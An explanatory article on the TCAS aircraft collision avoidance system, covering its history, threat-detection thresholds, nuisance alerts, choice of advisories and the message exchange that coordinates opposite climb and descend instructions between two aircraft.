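# TCAS, the aircraft collision avoidance system, and what its coordinated advisories offer road users and pedestrians

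## What TCAS is and how it came about

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) is radio equipment on airliners that tracks nearby aircraft and, when one is about to come too close, instructs the pilots to climb, descend or limit their vertical speed. If the other aircraft also carries TCAS, the two units exchange messages so that one crew receives an upward instruction and the other a downward one. TCAS works independently of air traffic control and of the aircraft's own navigation systems. At least 25,000 aircraft worldwide carry it.

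The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which sponsored the development, planned three versions. TCAS I shows the pilot where other traffic is and sounds an alert, but gives no instructions. TCAS II adds instructions to climb or descend. TCAS III would have added left and right turns, but never reached airline service. Airliners carry TCAS II, and pilots generally mean that version when they say "TCAS". The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets standards for air travel, calls this type of equipment an "airborne collision avoidance system", or ACAS, in its rules. For many years TCAS II was the only product that met those rules.

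### The layers that keep aircraft apart

Several protections come before TCAS. Airspace design separates much of the traffic before takeoff. Planners route flights along airways, limit how many aircraft enter a busy region at once and assign altitudes by direction of travel. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) explains that eastbound aircraft fly at odd thousands of feet and westbound aircraft at even thousands. Two airliners that meet head-on should therefore already be 1,000 feet apart vertically.

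Air traffic controllers deal with the conflicts that remain. They normally keep aircraft three to five miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically by ordering changes of heading or altitude (Kuchar and Drumm, 2007, *The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System*). Their radar computers alert them when two projected paths converge.

Pilots also look out of the window for other aircraft. This is the main protection near a small airfield with no control tower, and elsewhere it is a weak backup to the controller. A pilot may see another aircraft too late, misjudge which way it is moving, or swerve to avoid it just as the other pilot swerves the same way.

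TCAS is for when all of this has failed, and the failures need not be dramatic. Young (2025) describes such a case in *80 Years of Aviation Safety*, from the viewpoint of a retired airline captain. An airliner is circling at 3,000 feet, with solid cloud above and mist below, when a small Cessna approaches. The Cessna's pilot is looking down at a chart. A controller notices and radios a warning to the airliner, but another pilot transmits on the frequency at the same moment and nobody hears the warning. A recorded voice in the airliner's cockpit then calls "descend, descend". The first officer overrides the autopilot and pitches down, the Cessna passes directly overhead, and a few seconds later the voice announces that the conflict is over.

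### Transponders

TCAS depends on other aircraft carrying a transponder, a small radio that replies automatically when it receives a particular pattern of pulses. Air traffic control introduced transponders for its own purposes. A ground radar sends the pulses, called an interrogation, and the reply contains an identity code and, with most types of transponder, the altitude measured by the aircraft's barometric instruments.

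TCAS sends the same kind of interrogation from the air, nominally once a second. It calculates the distance to the other aircraft from the time the reply takes to come back, which increases by about 12 microseconds per nautical mile. The reply also contains the other aircraft's altitude. A directional antenna gives a rough bearing, which is good enough to place a symbol on a screen but, as Kuchar and Drumm point out, generally too poor to tell whether a left or right turn would be safe. TCAS therefore advises only vertical manoeuvres.

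How much protection TCAS gives depends on the other aircraft's transponder. Older models reply to every interrogation they receive, so in crowded airspace their replies overlap and garble one another. Each newer Mode S transponder has a unique address, so TCAS can interrogate it individually, and two TCAS units use the same link to coordinate opposite instructions. If a transponder does not report altitude, TCAS can alert the pilot but cannot recommend a climb or descent. It cannot detect an aircraft with no working transponder. In September 2006 a Boeing 737 and an Embraer business jet collided over the Brazilian Amazon, killing all 154 people on the Boeing. Both aircraft had TCAS, but the Embraer's transponder had stopped operating and its crew did not know.

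### Warning, advice and automatic action

TCAS produces two kinds of alert. A traffic advisory (TA) comes 20 to 48 seconds before the predicted collision, depending on altitude. A voice says "traffic, traffic", and the symbol for the other aircraft, called the intruder, turns into a yellow circle. The crew should look for the intruder and get ready to manoeuvre. If the danger grows, a resolution advisory (RA) follows, 15 to 35 seconds before the predicted collision. The voice gives a command such as "climb, climb", and the vertical speed display marks the rates to fly in green and the rates to avoid in red. The pilot normally disconnects the autopilot and flies the manoeuvre by hand. Some RAs require no change and only rule out certain vertical speeds, for instance when a level aircraft is safe as long as it does not descend.

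A safety system can warn people, advise them or act for them. A TA is a warning, which alerts people to danger and leaves them to work out what to do. An RA is advice, which tells them what to do and leaves them to do it. Automatic action does it for them, as when a car brakes by itself before hitting the vehicle ahead. TCAS as most airlines use it takes no automatic action, although Airbus offers a function that lets the autopilot fly the RA.

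A system that gives instructions must meet a higher standard than one that only gives warnings, because an unnecessary warning distracts the pilot, whereas a wrong instruction can steer the aircraft into a collision it would have missed. Young quotes an FAA booklet in which the agency concedes that TCAS "may induce a near-midair collision" in certain circumstances. Such a system also depends more on the pilot than an automatic one would, since an RA protects no one until a pilot moves the controls. Kuchar and Drumm treat false alarms as a safety problem because pilots who lose trust in the system may ignore it.

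### From the Grand Canyon to the mandates

American airlines began looking for a collision avoidance device in 1955, when only two of the country's 20 en-route control centres used radar. The search became urgent after 30 June 1956, when a Trans World Airlines Super Constellation and a United Airlines DC-7 collided over the Grand Canyon, killing 128 people. Investigators found that clouds had left the crews less time to see each other, that the crews were busy giving passengers a view of the canyon, and that controllers had supplied too little information about traffic.

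A month earlier, John S. Morrell, a scientist at the Bendix Aviation Corporation, had proposed the central idea of TCAS, that an alarm should depend on the time left before two aircraft are closest rather than on the distance between them. Engineers now call this time tau. A fast jet five miles away will arrive much sooner than a light aircraft at the same distance.

It took more than thirty years to turn this into something airlines could use. The designs of the late 1950s and early 1960s relied mainly on passive sensing, with no cooperation from the other aircraft. They failed because they couldn't ensure that the two aircraft made compatible manoeuvres. Two pilots who each dodge without knowing what the other will do may steer into each other, and preventing that takes a reliable radio link between the aircraft.

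In the late 1960s and early 1970s, several manufacturers built systems in which aircraft communicated with each other. These performed well when test pilots flew staged encounters, but the FAA and the airlines concluded that around busy airports they would sound so many unnecessary alarms that crews would stop believing them. The systems also protected an aircraft only against others with the same equipment. *TCAS* (Harman, 1989) explains that this was a major obstacle because owners of small aircraft would have had little reason to buy a special transponder that made them visible to airliners but gave them no collision display.

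In 1974 the FAA narrowed its effort to the Beacon Collision Avoidance System (BCAS), which interrogated the transponders that aircraft already carried for air traffic control, so even the first airline to install it would gain protection against most of the traffic it met. Harman reports a 1983 estimate that the other aircraft had a transponder in 92 percent of an airliner's close encounters, and one that reported altitude in 61 percent.

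The signals were hard to use between aircraft because their formats dated from just after the Second World War and their designers had only ground radar in mind. When one aircraft signals another, part of the signal bounces off the surface below and arrives late, overlapping the original. Some knowledgeable people had thought the whole concept unworkable because of these echoes. To measure them, engineers at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory flew two aircraft over ocean, cities, deserts and frozen lakes. The worst case came over a calm sea with both antennas under the fuselage, where the echo was at times stronger than the signal itself. Their remedies included relying mainly on an antenna on top of the aircraft, and making the receiver less sensitive for about 20 microseconds after a strong pulse so that it missed most echoes.

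Midair collisions in the 1970s kept up the pressure for a collision avoidance system. In 1976 a British Airways Trident and a Yugoslav DC-9 collided over Croatia, killing 176 people. On 25 September 1978 a Pacific Southwest Airlines Boeing 727 struck a Cessna near San Diego after its crew lost sight of the smaller aircraft and did not tell the controllers. The collision killed 144 people. In 1981 the FAA adopted an enhanced form of BCAS and renamed it TCAS. Piedmont Airlines flew a prototype for about 900 hours in 1982 with the displays hidden from the pilots, so that observers could judge the advisories without anyone acting on them. In 1987 it flew about 1,200 more hours with pilots free to follow the advisories.

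By then a third American accident had prompted Congress to act. On 31 August 1986 a light Piper strayed into controlled airspace over Cerritos, California, and collided with a DC-9, killing 82 people in the air and on the ground. The FAA had proposed requiring TCAS on large airliners, but the law that the president signed on 30 December 1987 set a deadline. Every commercial aircraft with more than 30 passenger seats would need TCAS II by 30 December 1991 (GAO, 1988). Congress later moved the deadline to the end of 1993. Harman put the price of a unit at about $70,000 before installation. The Flight Safety Foundation (1992) reported that about 70 percent of the nation's airliners had one by then.

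In November 1996 a Saudi Boeing 747 and a Kazakh Ilyushin 76 collided near Delhi, killing 349 people. Neither aircraft had TCAS, and no rule required it. ICAO made the equipment compulsory worldwide from January 2003 for turbine-powered aircraft with more than 30 passenger seats or a take-off weight above 15,000 kg, and from 2005 lowered the thresholds to 19 seats and 5,700 kg. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/343* (2025) keeps those lower thresholds and accepts either the latest version of TCAS II or ACAS Xa, a successor whose advisories come from a table computed in advance.

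The software changed as airlines gained experience with it:

- Version 6.04a (1993) reduced nuisance alerts, which work as designed but which the crew did not need, at low altitude and when aircraft were levelling off.
- Version 7.0 (1997) filtered out aircraft that would pass well to one side, and allowed an RA to change direction partway through an encounter between two aircraft with TCAS.
- Version 7.1 (2008) made that change of direction possible in cases that 7.0 missed, and replaced the call "adjust vertical speed" with "level off".

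MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Evaluation of TCAS II Version 7.1* (2009) describes both changes as safety corrections. Some pilots had responded to the advisory "adjust vertical speed" by adjusting it the wrong way. The cases that version 7.0 missed included the 2002 collision over Überlingen, Germany, where one crew manoeuvred against its advisory.

### The collision rate since 1970

Mid-air collisions between large jets have become extremely rare. Katz and colleagues calculate that the risk has fallen by a factor of nearly one hundred since 1970, to about one collision in every 650 million flight hours, while jet transports worldwide now fly eight times as many hours, more than 75 million a year.

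TCAS cannot account for all of that fall, because much of it came too early. Kuchar and Drumm, whose figures ran to 2004, found a tenfold drop since 1970, to about one collision in 100 million hours, and attributed it to better surveillance of traffic and constant work on procedures. The first commercial TCAS units flew in 1990, and the worldwide requirement took effect in 2003. In the meantime, controllers had gained transponders that report altitude, computers that alert them to converging aircraft and, from the 1980s, Mode S. When Congress passed its law, no two airliners under American air traffic control had collided since 1965.

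There are also too few collisions to divide the credit exactly. At today's traffic, one collision in 650 million hours is about one every nine years, so a single accident would change the rate considerably. Simulation gives a better idea of what TCAS adds. Katz and colleagues cite an estimate that it cuts the risk about eightfold when only one of the two aircraft carries it, though this depends on how the simulated pilots respond. Young mentions estimates that TCAS has saved thousands of lives, but adds that the true number is hard to establish.

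Road collisions are far more common than midair collisions. Drivers already receive warnings, and many cars can brake by themselves, but a driver and a pedestrian on a collision course do not receive coordinated instructions as two airline crews do. Could a system that tells both parties what to do also work on the road? Such a system was easier to introduce in aviation because most aircraft already carried the necessary radio, the people receiving the advice were trained professionals, and the law could require a few thousand airlines and operators to buy the remaining equipment.

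## How TCAS decides when to alert and which way to send the pilot

About once a second, TCAS works out whether each aircraft it tracks will soon come too close and, if so, whether its own pilot should go up or down. It does this using a handful of measurements and a fixed set of rules. EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Guide* (2025), a handbook from the European air traffic management organisation, describes the logic as deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always produce the same advisory. There are so many rules, however, that it is hard to predict during a flight exactly what a unit will do. In *A TCAS-II Resolution Advisory Detection Algorithm*, Munoz, Narkawicz and Chamberlain (2013) turned the RA rules into a mathematical model for NASA and proved that, given accurate measurements and a simple model of how aircraft move, their algorithm finds every encounter that leads to an RA within a chosen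 period.

### Tracking

TCAS can track an intruder's distance more easily than its altitude, because successive distances give the closing speed directly, while transponders report altitude in steps. According to EUROCONTROL, the steps are 25 feet for newer equipment and 100 feet for older, and about a quarter of the aircraft its Mode S radars observe still use 100-foot steps. TCAS estimates an intruder's vertical speed by timing how long it takes to move from one step to the next. An aircraft climbing at 500 feet per minute crosses a 100-foot step every 12 seconds and a 25-foot step every 3 seconds, so TCAS is slower to detect that a climb has begun or ended when the intruder has older equipment. If the altitude track is poor, TCAS may delay an RA or issue none.

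TCAS works out every aircraft's altitude from the same standard air pressure, whatever pressure the crews have set on their own altimeters. Two crews using different settings can read different altitudes while flying at the same height. In EUROCONTROL's example, one altimeter shows 6,000 feet and the other 5,000, although the aircraft are level with each other.

### Testing for a threat

TCAS applies a range test to each intruder and, if the intruder meets it, an altitude test. It normally issues an RA only if the intruder meets both tests in the same one-second cycle.

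In its simplest form, the range test uses tau, the time left until the two aircraft are nearest each other (their closest point of approach):

tau = distance ÷ closing speed

Between 5,000 and 10,000 feet, the threshold for an RA is 25 seconds. An intruder closing at 600 knots (nautical miles per hour) therefore triggers an RA at 4.2 nautical miles, and one closing at 120 knots triggers one at 0.8 nautical miles.

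Plain tau fails when aircraft converge slowly. If one aircraft overtakes another with a closing speed of only 20 knots, tau does not fall to 25 seconds until they are 0.14 nautical miles (about 840 feet) apart. Two aircraft flying side by side have no closing speed, so they would never trigger an alert however near they were, even though a slight turn by either could bring them together within seconds.

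The designers dealt with this by adding a minimum distance, called DMOD (short for "distance modification"), to the formula. With r for the distance between the aircraft and v for their closing speed:

modified tau = (r² − DMOD²) / (r × v)

If r is smaller than DMOD, TCAS sets modified tau to zero, so the range test is met at any closing speed. The modification makes little difference at long distances. With the DMOD of 0.55 nautical miles used between 5,000 and 10,000 feet, the 600-knot intruder triggers an RA at 4.24 nautical miles instead of 4.17, while the 20-knot intruder triggers one at 0.62 instead of 0.14.

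Kuchar (2006), in *Evaluation of Proposed Changes to the ACAS Modified Tau Calculation*, explains that modified tau estimates the earliest moment at which a collision could happen if the intruder began accelerating towards the TCAS aircraft at a constant ⅓ g (a third of the acceleration of gravity). The values of DMOD fit this assumption. An object accelerating at ⅓ g from rest covers 0.55 nautical miles in 25 seconds and 1.08 in 35 seconds, and the DMODs for those warning times are 0.55 and 1.10 nautical miles.

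The formula is an approximation, because an exact solution for constant acceleration requires a more complicated equation. Kuchar reports that in some slow encounters it underestimates the time to collision by more than 20 seconds. TCAS treats the interval between modified tau and plain tau as the window in which a collision could occur. It projects the altitudes of both aircraft at the start and end of that window and uses the smaller separation, or zero if the aircraft would cross in between. If the window opens much too early, TCAS may include a crossing that will be over well before the aircraft are close, and so choose the wrong direction. In one simulated encounter near 35,000 feet, it told the pilot to descend, but the intruder descended too, and the aircraft stayed close until they nearly collided. With the exact formula, TCAS told the pilot to climb through the intruder's altitude,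 and the aircraft passed safely.

Kuchar tested two alternative formulas in simulation, with 200,000 encounters for each combination of formula, equipment, pilot response and altitude band. Both resolved many of the slow encounters, which were common only in the highest band. But over all altitudes, they slightly increased the risk when the intruder had no TCAS. Nobody had identified a real incident caused by the approximation, and Kuchar concluded that the results did not justify either change. EUROCONTROL's 2025 guide still gives the original formula.

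The altitude test works similarly. TCAS calculates a vertical tau, the altitude difference divided by the rate at which it is shrinking, and compares it with a time threshold. Since that calculation also fails when the rate is small, TCAS uses a fixed altitude threshold too. At 35,000 feet, this threshold is 700 feet, so two level aircraft meet the test if they are within 700 feet vertically, but not if they have the normal 1,000 feet between them.

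### Sensitivity levels and the altitudes where RAs stop

TCAS groups its thresholds into sensitivity levels, which depend on altitude. The FAA's booklet on version 7.1 gives the following values. The last column is the vertical separation that TCAS aims for at the closest point of approach when it chooses an RA.

| Own altitude (feet) | Level | TA time (s) | RA time (s) | DMOD for RA (nautical miles) | Altitude threshold for RA (feet) | Required separation (feet) |
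|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1,000 above ground | 2 | 20 | no RA | – | – | – |
| 1,000–2,350 above ground | 3 | 25 | 15 | 0.20 | 600 | 300 |
| 2,350–5,000 | 4 | 30 | 20 | 0.35 | 600 | 300 |
| 5,000–10,000 | 5 | 40 | 25 | 0.55 | 600 | 350 |
| 10,000–20,000 | 6 | 45 | 30 | 0.80 | 600 | 400 |
| 20,000–42,000 | 7 | 48 | 35 | 1.10 | 700 | 600 |
| Above 42,000 | 7 | 48 | 35 | 1.10 | 800 | 700 |

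Together, these thresholds define a protected volume of airspace around the aircraft. This volume extends further towards an intruder that is closing quickly. It is large at high altitude, which gives pilots more time. Using the high-altitude thresholds near airports, where aircraft routinely fly closer together, would cause many more unnecessary alerts. When two aircraft with TCAS meet, both use the higher of their two sensitivity levels, but each bases its required separation on its own altitude.

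Close to the ground, TCAS withholds some advisories so that it does not send an aircraft into terrain or distract a crew during takeoff or landing. EUROCONTROL gives these limits, measured above the ground:

- "Increase descent" stops below 1,550 feet.
- "Descend" stops below 1,100 feet.
- All RAs stop below 1,000 feet.
- The spoken "traffic, traffic" stops below 500 feet, although the symbol still appears on the display.

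Each limit is 100 feet higher for a climbing aircraft and 100 feet lower for a descending one, which prevents advisories from switching on and off over hilly ground. TCAS also suspends RAs while a ground-proximity or wind-shear warning is sounding, and for ten seconds afterwards. On some aircraft, installers block "climb" advisories at high altitude or in the landing configuration, when the aircraft may not be able to climb fast enough.

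### Nuisance alerts

A larger protected volume triggers alerts for more real threats, but also for more aircraft that would have passed safely. Under ICAO's definition, quoted by EUROCONTROL, an RA above about 10,000 feet is a nuisance unless the aircraft would otherwise have come within 2.0 nautical miles horizontally and 750 feet vertically of each other at the same moment. Below that altitude, the horizontal figure is 1.2 nautical miles. Applying the definition takes recorded data, so a crew cannot tell at the time whether an RA is a nuisance. In Europe, more than two-thirds of RAs begin while the aircraft still have the separation that controllers require.

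Many nuisance RAs come from aircraft that are about to level off. Suppose a jet above 20,000 feet is climbing at 3,000 feet per minute and will level off 1,000 feet below an airliner in level flight. It climbs 1,750 feet in 35 seconds, so its vertical tau reaches the 35-second threshold when it is 1,750 feet below the airliner, with 750 feet left to climb. If the range test is also met, the crew receives an RA even though the autopilot is about to level off, because TCAS has no access to the altitude the crew has selected. At 1,500 feet per minute, the jet would reach the threshold 875 feet below the airliner, but it levels off before then.

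ICAO therefore recommends climbing or descending at no more than 1,500 feet per minute over the last 1,000 feet when the pilot knows of traffic at the next altitude. According to the FAA booklet, many airlines are reluctant to tell crews to do this, because a slower climb or descent uses more fuel and the crew might disturb the automatic level-off.

To protect the level aircraft in such encounters, TCAS uses a shorter vertical time threshold, 25 seconds instead of 35 above 20,000 feet, which gives it time to detect that the other aircraft is levelling off. If an RA is still necessary, it usually goes first to the aircraft that is climbing or descending.

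Other nuisance RAs happen because range and closing speed alone do not show how far to one side the intruder will pass, so the range test assumes a collision course. The filter added in version 7.0 suppresses the RA when TCAS can reliably estimate that the horizontal miss distance will exceed DMOD. The estimate relies on the intruder's bearing, and TCAS stops using the estimate if either aircraft manoeuvres. Even correctly flown approaches to closely spaced parallel runways can produce RAs, since the aircraft may be closer together than DMOD.

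Unnecessary RAs also affect other traffic. Early studies suggested that 90 percent of RAs would require an altitude change of less than 300 feet. According to the FAA, experience with version 6.04a showed that aircraft often moved much further and disrupted controllers' work. Version 7.0 reduced the number of RAs and the size of the deviations. Katz and colleagues report that nuisance alerts have still remained frequent as traffic has grown, particularly around busy airports. They add that the logic is hard to adjust because changing one rule can alter the collision risk and alert rate in ways that are difficult to predict.

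### Choosing a direction and a strength

Once TCAS identifies an intruder as a threat, it chooses the advisory's direction, up or down, known as its sense. It projects the intruder's path to the closest point of approach and calculates where its own aircraft would be by then after a standard climb or a standard descent. Both calculations assume that the pilot starts to respond after five seconds, accelerates vertically at ¼ g and then holds 1,500 feet per minute. TCAS normally chooses the direction that gives the greater vertical separation.

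If that direction would take the aircraft through the intruder's altitude, TCAS chooses the other, provided that it still achieves the required separation. Suppose an airliner is level at 8,000 feet, 25 seconds from the closest point of approach. The intruder is 400 feet below and climbing at 1,200 feet per minute, so it would end up 100 feet above the airliner. A standard manoeuvre moves the airliner about 460 feet in that time. Descending would produce 560 feet of separation but take the airliner through the intruder's altitude. Climbing would produce 360 feet, slightly more than the required 350, so TCAS tells the pilot to climb. If the intruder then levels off below the airliner, the climb is still safe, whereas a descent could have caused a collision.

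If only a crossing manoeuvre provides enough separation, TCAS advises one and adds the word "crossing" to the spoken command. It may delay a crossing RA, for example when one aircraft is level and the other, at least 600 feet above or below, might also level off.

TCAS then chooses the mildest advisory in that direction that provides the required separation. Katz and colleagues illustrate this with four options for an aircraft that needs 400 feet of separation: limit the climb to 500 feet per minute, stop climbing, descend at 1,500 feet per minute, or descend at 2,500. The first two provide too little separation, so TCAS chooses the descent at 1,500 feet per minute. A mild advisory keeps the aircraft close to the altitude its controller expects. The "level off" advisory in version 7.1 is an exception because it can be stronger than the encounter requires.

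Pilots' behaviour also influenced which advisory TCAS issues first. When a climbing aircraft and a descending one approach each other but are still well apart in altitude, both crews probably intend to level off, so TCAS begins by telling them to reduce their vertical speed. The FAA says earlier software often told a descending crew to climb, and pilots ignored most RAs that told them to reverse direction.

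TCAS reassesses the encounter every second. If the intruder manoeuvres so that the projected separation becomes too small, TCAS can reverse the direction of the advisory or strengthen it, for example from a descent at 1,500 feet per minute to one at 2,500. For a strengthened advisory, it assumes that the pilot, already alert, responds within 2.5 seconds.

If the aircraft gains the required separation before the closest point of approach, TCAS weakens the advisory to "level off" so that the crew does not climb or descend further than necessary. TCAS must wait at least ten seconds after the RA begins before weakening it, but can strengthen it immediately. When the distance between the aircraft starts to increase, TCAS announces "clear of conflict".

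When there are several intruders, TCAS looks for one advisory that will keep the aircraft safe from all of them, such as a climb above the whole group. Sometimes it tells the pilot not to climb or descend, so that the aircraft passes between them. The FAA notes that the required separation from every intruder may not be possible.

### A worked example at 35,000 feet

Two airliners are flying level at 35,000 feet, directly towards each other, each at 480 knots. Their closing speed is 960 knots, or 0.267 nautical miles per second. At this altitude an RA occurs when modified tau falls to 35 seconds, and DMOD is 1.10 nautical miles. The distance r at which that happens satisfies:

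(r² − 1.10²) / (r × 0.267) = 35

The solution is r ≈ 9.5 nautical miles. Plain tau would give 9.3, so DMOD makes little difference at this speed. The same calculation for a TA, with a 48-second threshold and a DMOD of 1.30, gives 12.9 nautical miles. The crews therefore have about 13 seconds between "traffic, traffic" and the instruction to manoeuvre.

The aircraft are at the same altitude, so climbing and descending would produce the same separation. In practice, a small difference in measured altitude or a message from the other aircraft's TCAS decides the direction. Suppose that one airliner receives "climb" and the other continues level. Advisories that only limit vertical speed would gain nothing, because the aircraft is already level. The gain from a standard climb has three parts, where 1,500 feet per minute is 25 feet per second and ¼ g is about 8 feet per second squared:

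- During the five-second delay, the aircraft gains no height.
- Accelerating to 25 feet per second takes 25 ÷ 8 ≈ 3.1 seconds. The average speed is half of that, so the gain is 12.5 × 3.1 ≈ 39 feet.
- The remaining time is 35 − 5 − 3.1 = 26.9 seconds, which adds 26.9 × 25 ≈ 672 feet.

The total is about 710 feet, compared with the 600 feet required. A pilot who starts to climb 9.4 seconds after the RA would still gain 600 feet. A pilot who responds on time gains 600 feet about 4.4 seconds before the closest point of approach. TCAS then changes the advisory to "level off", so the final separation would be a little less than 710 feet. If the other airliner descended at the same time, the separation would be about twice as great.

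A change in the intruder's path can use up this margin. If the other airliner starts climbing at 1,000 feet per minute ten seconds after the RA, it will be about 420 feet higher by the closest point of approach, leaving only 290 feet of separation. If TCAS changes the advisory to "increase climb" with 22 seconds left and the pilot responds within 2.5 seconds, the faster climb adds about 310 feet and brings the separation back to 600 feet.

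The same calculation for other altitudes shows that the margin depends on the warning time. A single climbing aircraft gains about 590 feet in 30 seconds, 460 in 25 and 340 in 20, all more than the required separation. In the lowest band with RAs, between 1,000 and 2,350 feet above the ground, it gains only about 210 feet in 15 seconds, short of the required 300. If both aircraft start level at the same altitude, the remaining 90 feet or so must come from a stronger advisory or from the other aircraft moving the opposite way.

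### Why TCAS does not advise turns

A turn would often move an airliner farther than a climb. In the example above, an aircraft that began a 25-degree bank about 8 seconds after the RA would move roughly 5,000 feet to one side by the closest point of approach. The difficulty for TCAS is determining which side the intruder will pass on.

Burgess, Altman and Wood (1994), in *TCAS: Maneuvering Aircraft in the Horizontal Plane*, studied this problem at Lincoln Laboratory for TCAS III, which was to estimate the horizontal miss distance m from the rate at which the intruder's bearing changed:

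m = r² × (rate of change of bearing) / v

Because the formula multiplies the bearing rate by the square of the distance, a small error in that rate becomes very large when the intruder is far away. The antenna was accurate to one or two degrees in ideal conditions, but on an aircraft, reflections from the tail, the engines and other antennas distorted its measurements. In a computer model of a Boeing 727, errors exceeded 20 degrees for signals from directly behind.

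Even for a 727 with no other antennas nearby, the typical error in the bearing rate was 0.24 degrees per second. At 9.5 nautical miles and a closing speed of 960 knots, that makes the estimated miss distance wrong by 1.4 nautical miles, or about 8,500 feet. A turn based on such an estimate could easily take the aircraft towards the intruder.

The researchers then simulated 50,000 encounters for each of several antenna arrangements. With perfect measurements, about a third of the RAs called for turns. With other antennas placed as they might be on a real aircraft, the share fell to about 10 percent. The errors also weakened the filter for intruders that would pass well to one side. It removed 49 percent of the RAs with perfect measurements but only 8 percent with the worst arrangement tested.

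TCAS III would also have had difficulty checking whether a turn was working. In simulated encounters with 30 seconds left, 23 seconds passed before the estimates clearly separated pilots who had turned from those who had not. That left 7 seconds for a new advisory, but the pilot and the aircraft could each take 3 to 7 seconds to respond. A climb or descent is easier to monitor because the intruder's replies include its altitude.

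Sources differ on whether turns or vertical manoeuvres would cause less disruption. Burgess, Altman and Wood argued that turns would usually interfere less with air traffic control, because controllers leave much less room between aircraft vertically than horizontally. They also argued that pilots who turned would be more likely to keep the intruder in sight. Katz and colleagues consider vertical manoeuvres less disruptive, since the aircraft stays on its horizontal route, and add that airliners generally manoeuvre better vertically than horizontally. TCAS kept to vertical manoeuvres because of the measurement errors. In September 1993 the FAA announced that it would no longer support TCAS III, and proposed a successor in which each aircraft would transmit its position and velocity to the other.

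## How two aircraft are given opposite instructions

TCAS chooses a direction by projecting the intruder's path. If the intruder also carries TCAS, that projection may soon be wrong, because the other crew may be about to climb or descend on its own TCAS instruction.

In the head-on encounter at 35,000 feet, a standard climb or descent moves an aircraft about 710 feet by the closest point of approach. If both crews move, the vertical separation at that point depends on the combination:

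| | Aircraft B climbs | Aircraft B descends |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft A climbs | 0 feet | about 1,420 feet |
| Aircraft A descends | about 1,420 feet | 0 feet |

If only one crew moved, the aircraft would pass 710 feet apart, which is farther than if both moved in the same direction.

### Why two identical systems need a tie-break

Game theorists call a choice like this a coordination game. Both sides want the same outcome and either safe combination will do, but they have no basis for choosing between the two. Two people walking towards each other on a pavement have this problem when both step to the same side, stop, and then both step to the other side.

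Two units that apply the same rules to the same inputs choose the same direction, but the aircraft need opposite ones. Better software does not solve this problem, and choosing at random helps only partly. If each unit independently chose "up" with probability p, the chance of opposite directions would be 2p(1 − p), which is never more than one half.

Two pedestrians who step the same way can stop and try again until they choose different sides. An airliner can't stop, and each attempt takes it about eight seconds, five for the pilot to react and three to reach the new vertical speed. Only four attempts fit into 35 seconds. If both aircraft chose up or down at random each time, one pair in 16 would choose the same direction on all four attempts, and many of the others would choose opposite directions too late to gain much vertical separation.

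If everyone keeps right, two people who meet head-on pass safely without communicating. The international rules of the air likewise require pilots who meet head-on to both turn right. This works because one person's right is the other's left when they face each other, so the same rule moves them apart. But "up" is the same direction for both aircraft, so "always climb" cannot separate them. A rule based on heading, such as "eastbound aircraft climb", would work head-on but fail for two eastbound aircraft on converging tracks.

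In most encounters, the positions of the two aircraft determine which one should climb. If one is 300 feet above the other and both are level, both units calculate that the higher aircraft should climb and the lower one descend. This method becomes unreliable when the altitudes are nearly equal, because each unit knows its own altitude precisely but receives a rounded figure for the other aircraft. For example, if aircraft A is at 35,040 feet, aircraft B is at 35,020, and both transponders report in 100-foot steps, each unit receives 35,000 feet as the other's altitude. A's unit calculates that A is 40 feet higher, and B's unit calculates that B is 20 feet higher. Both would choose a climb, and the aircraft would stay 20 feet apart.

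### The exchange of messages

The TCAS units on the two aircraft coordinate opposite instructions over the Mode S link. Their messages use the same two frequencies as the tracking signals, so coordination needs no additional radio. The FAA booklet describes the sequence of messages.

Before choosing a direction, a TCAS unit checks whether it has received a restriction from the other aircraft. If it has not, it chooses based on the geometry of the encounter, as it would against an aircraft without TCAS, and then sends the other aircraft a restriction. For example, a unit that has chosen to climb sends the equivalent of "do not climb". A unit that has received a restriction chooses an advisory that complies with it and sends a matching restriction back.

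In most encounters one unit declares the threat slightly before the other. In the head-on example, the exchange might run as follows:

1. With 35 seconds left, A's unit declares B a threat, chooses "climb" and sends "do not climb" to B.
2. Half a second later, B's unit declares A a threat. The restriction rules out every upward advisory, so it looks for the mildest downward one that provides 600 feet of separation. This is "descend". It sends "do not descend" to A.
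3. Both units repeat their messages once a second until the RA ends.

The repetition guards against lost messages. If one message in ten failed at random, three in a row would fail one time in a thousand.

The restriction covers direction only. Each unit calculates how strong its own advisory must be, so an aircraft that has received "do not climb" may level off, continue a descent or descend faster. This makes sense because each unit has better information about its own aircraft, including its exact vertical speed and any advisories that the installer has blocked.

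Katz and colleagues call this a leader-follower scheme and compare it with global coordination, in which the aircraft would share all their measurements and jointly choose the best pair of manoeuvres. Global coordination would give better results in principle, but it requires more communication and computing and has difficulty when the measurements are very uncertain. Katz and colleagues judge the leader-follower scheme simpler to implement, although it produces some bad pairings. Suppose that A chooses to descend and B is a heavy aircraft on which the installer has blocked "climb" at high altitude. The strongest advisory B's unit can then give is not to descend. A joint choice would have sent B down and A up, for 1,420 feet of separation instead of 710.

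Even the poorer pairing exceeds the 600 feet required, because each unit looks for an advisory that would be sufficient if the intruder continued on its path. The messages mainly stop one manoeuvre from cancelling the other. When both crews manoeuvre correctly, the aircraft end up with more separation than they need.

### When both choose at once

Occasionally both units declare a threat at the same moment, before either has received a message from the other. Each then chooses a direction from the geometry of the encounter, and they may choose the same one. According to the FAA booklet, the aircraft with the higher Mode S address then detects the clash and switches to the opposite direction, while the other aircraft keeps its choice.

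The address is a good tie-break because it doesn't depend on the encounter. Every aircraft has a different address, so one is always higher, and both units can compare them without measuring anything. The units exchange messages every second, so they should resolve the clash before either crew has maneuvered much.

The FAA lists one other exception. Since version 7.0, a unit may under certain conditions overrule a choice it has received if that choice would make the two aircraft cross in altitude. If the encounter changes later, only the aircraft with the lower address may reverse the two instructions, and only once.

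Katz and colleagues describe the scheme differently from the FAA. They say that in both TCAS and ACAS X, the aircraft with the lower Mode S address always leads and selects its action first. The two accounts agree about a tie but conflict when the aircraft with the higher address declares a threat first. In the FAA's account, that aircraft's choice normally stands and the other complies, whereas in Katz and colleagues' account the other aircraft still chooses first.

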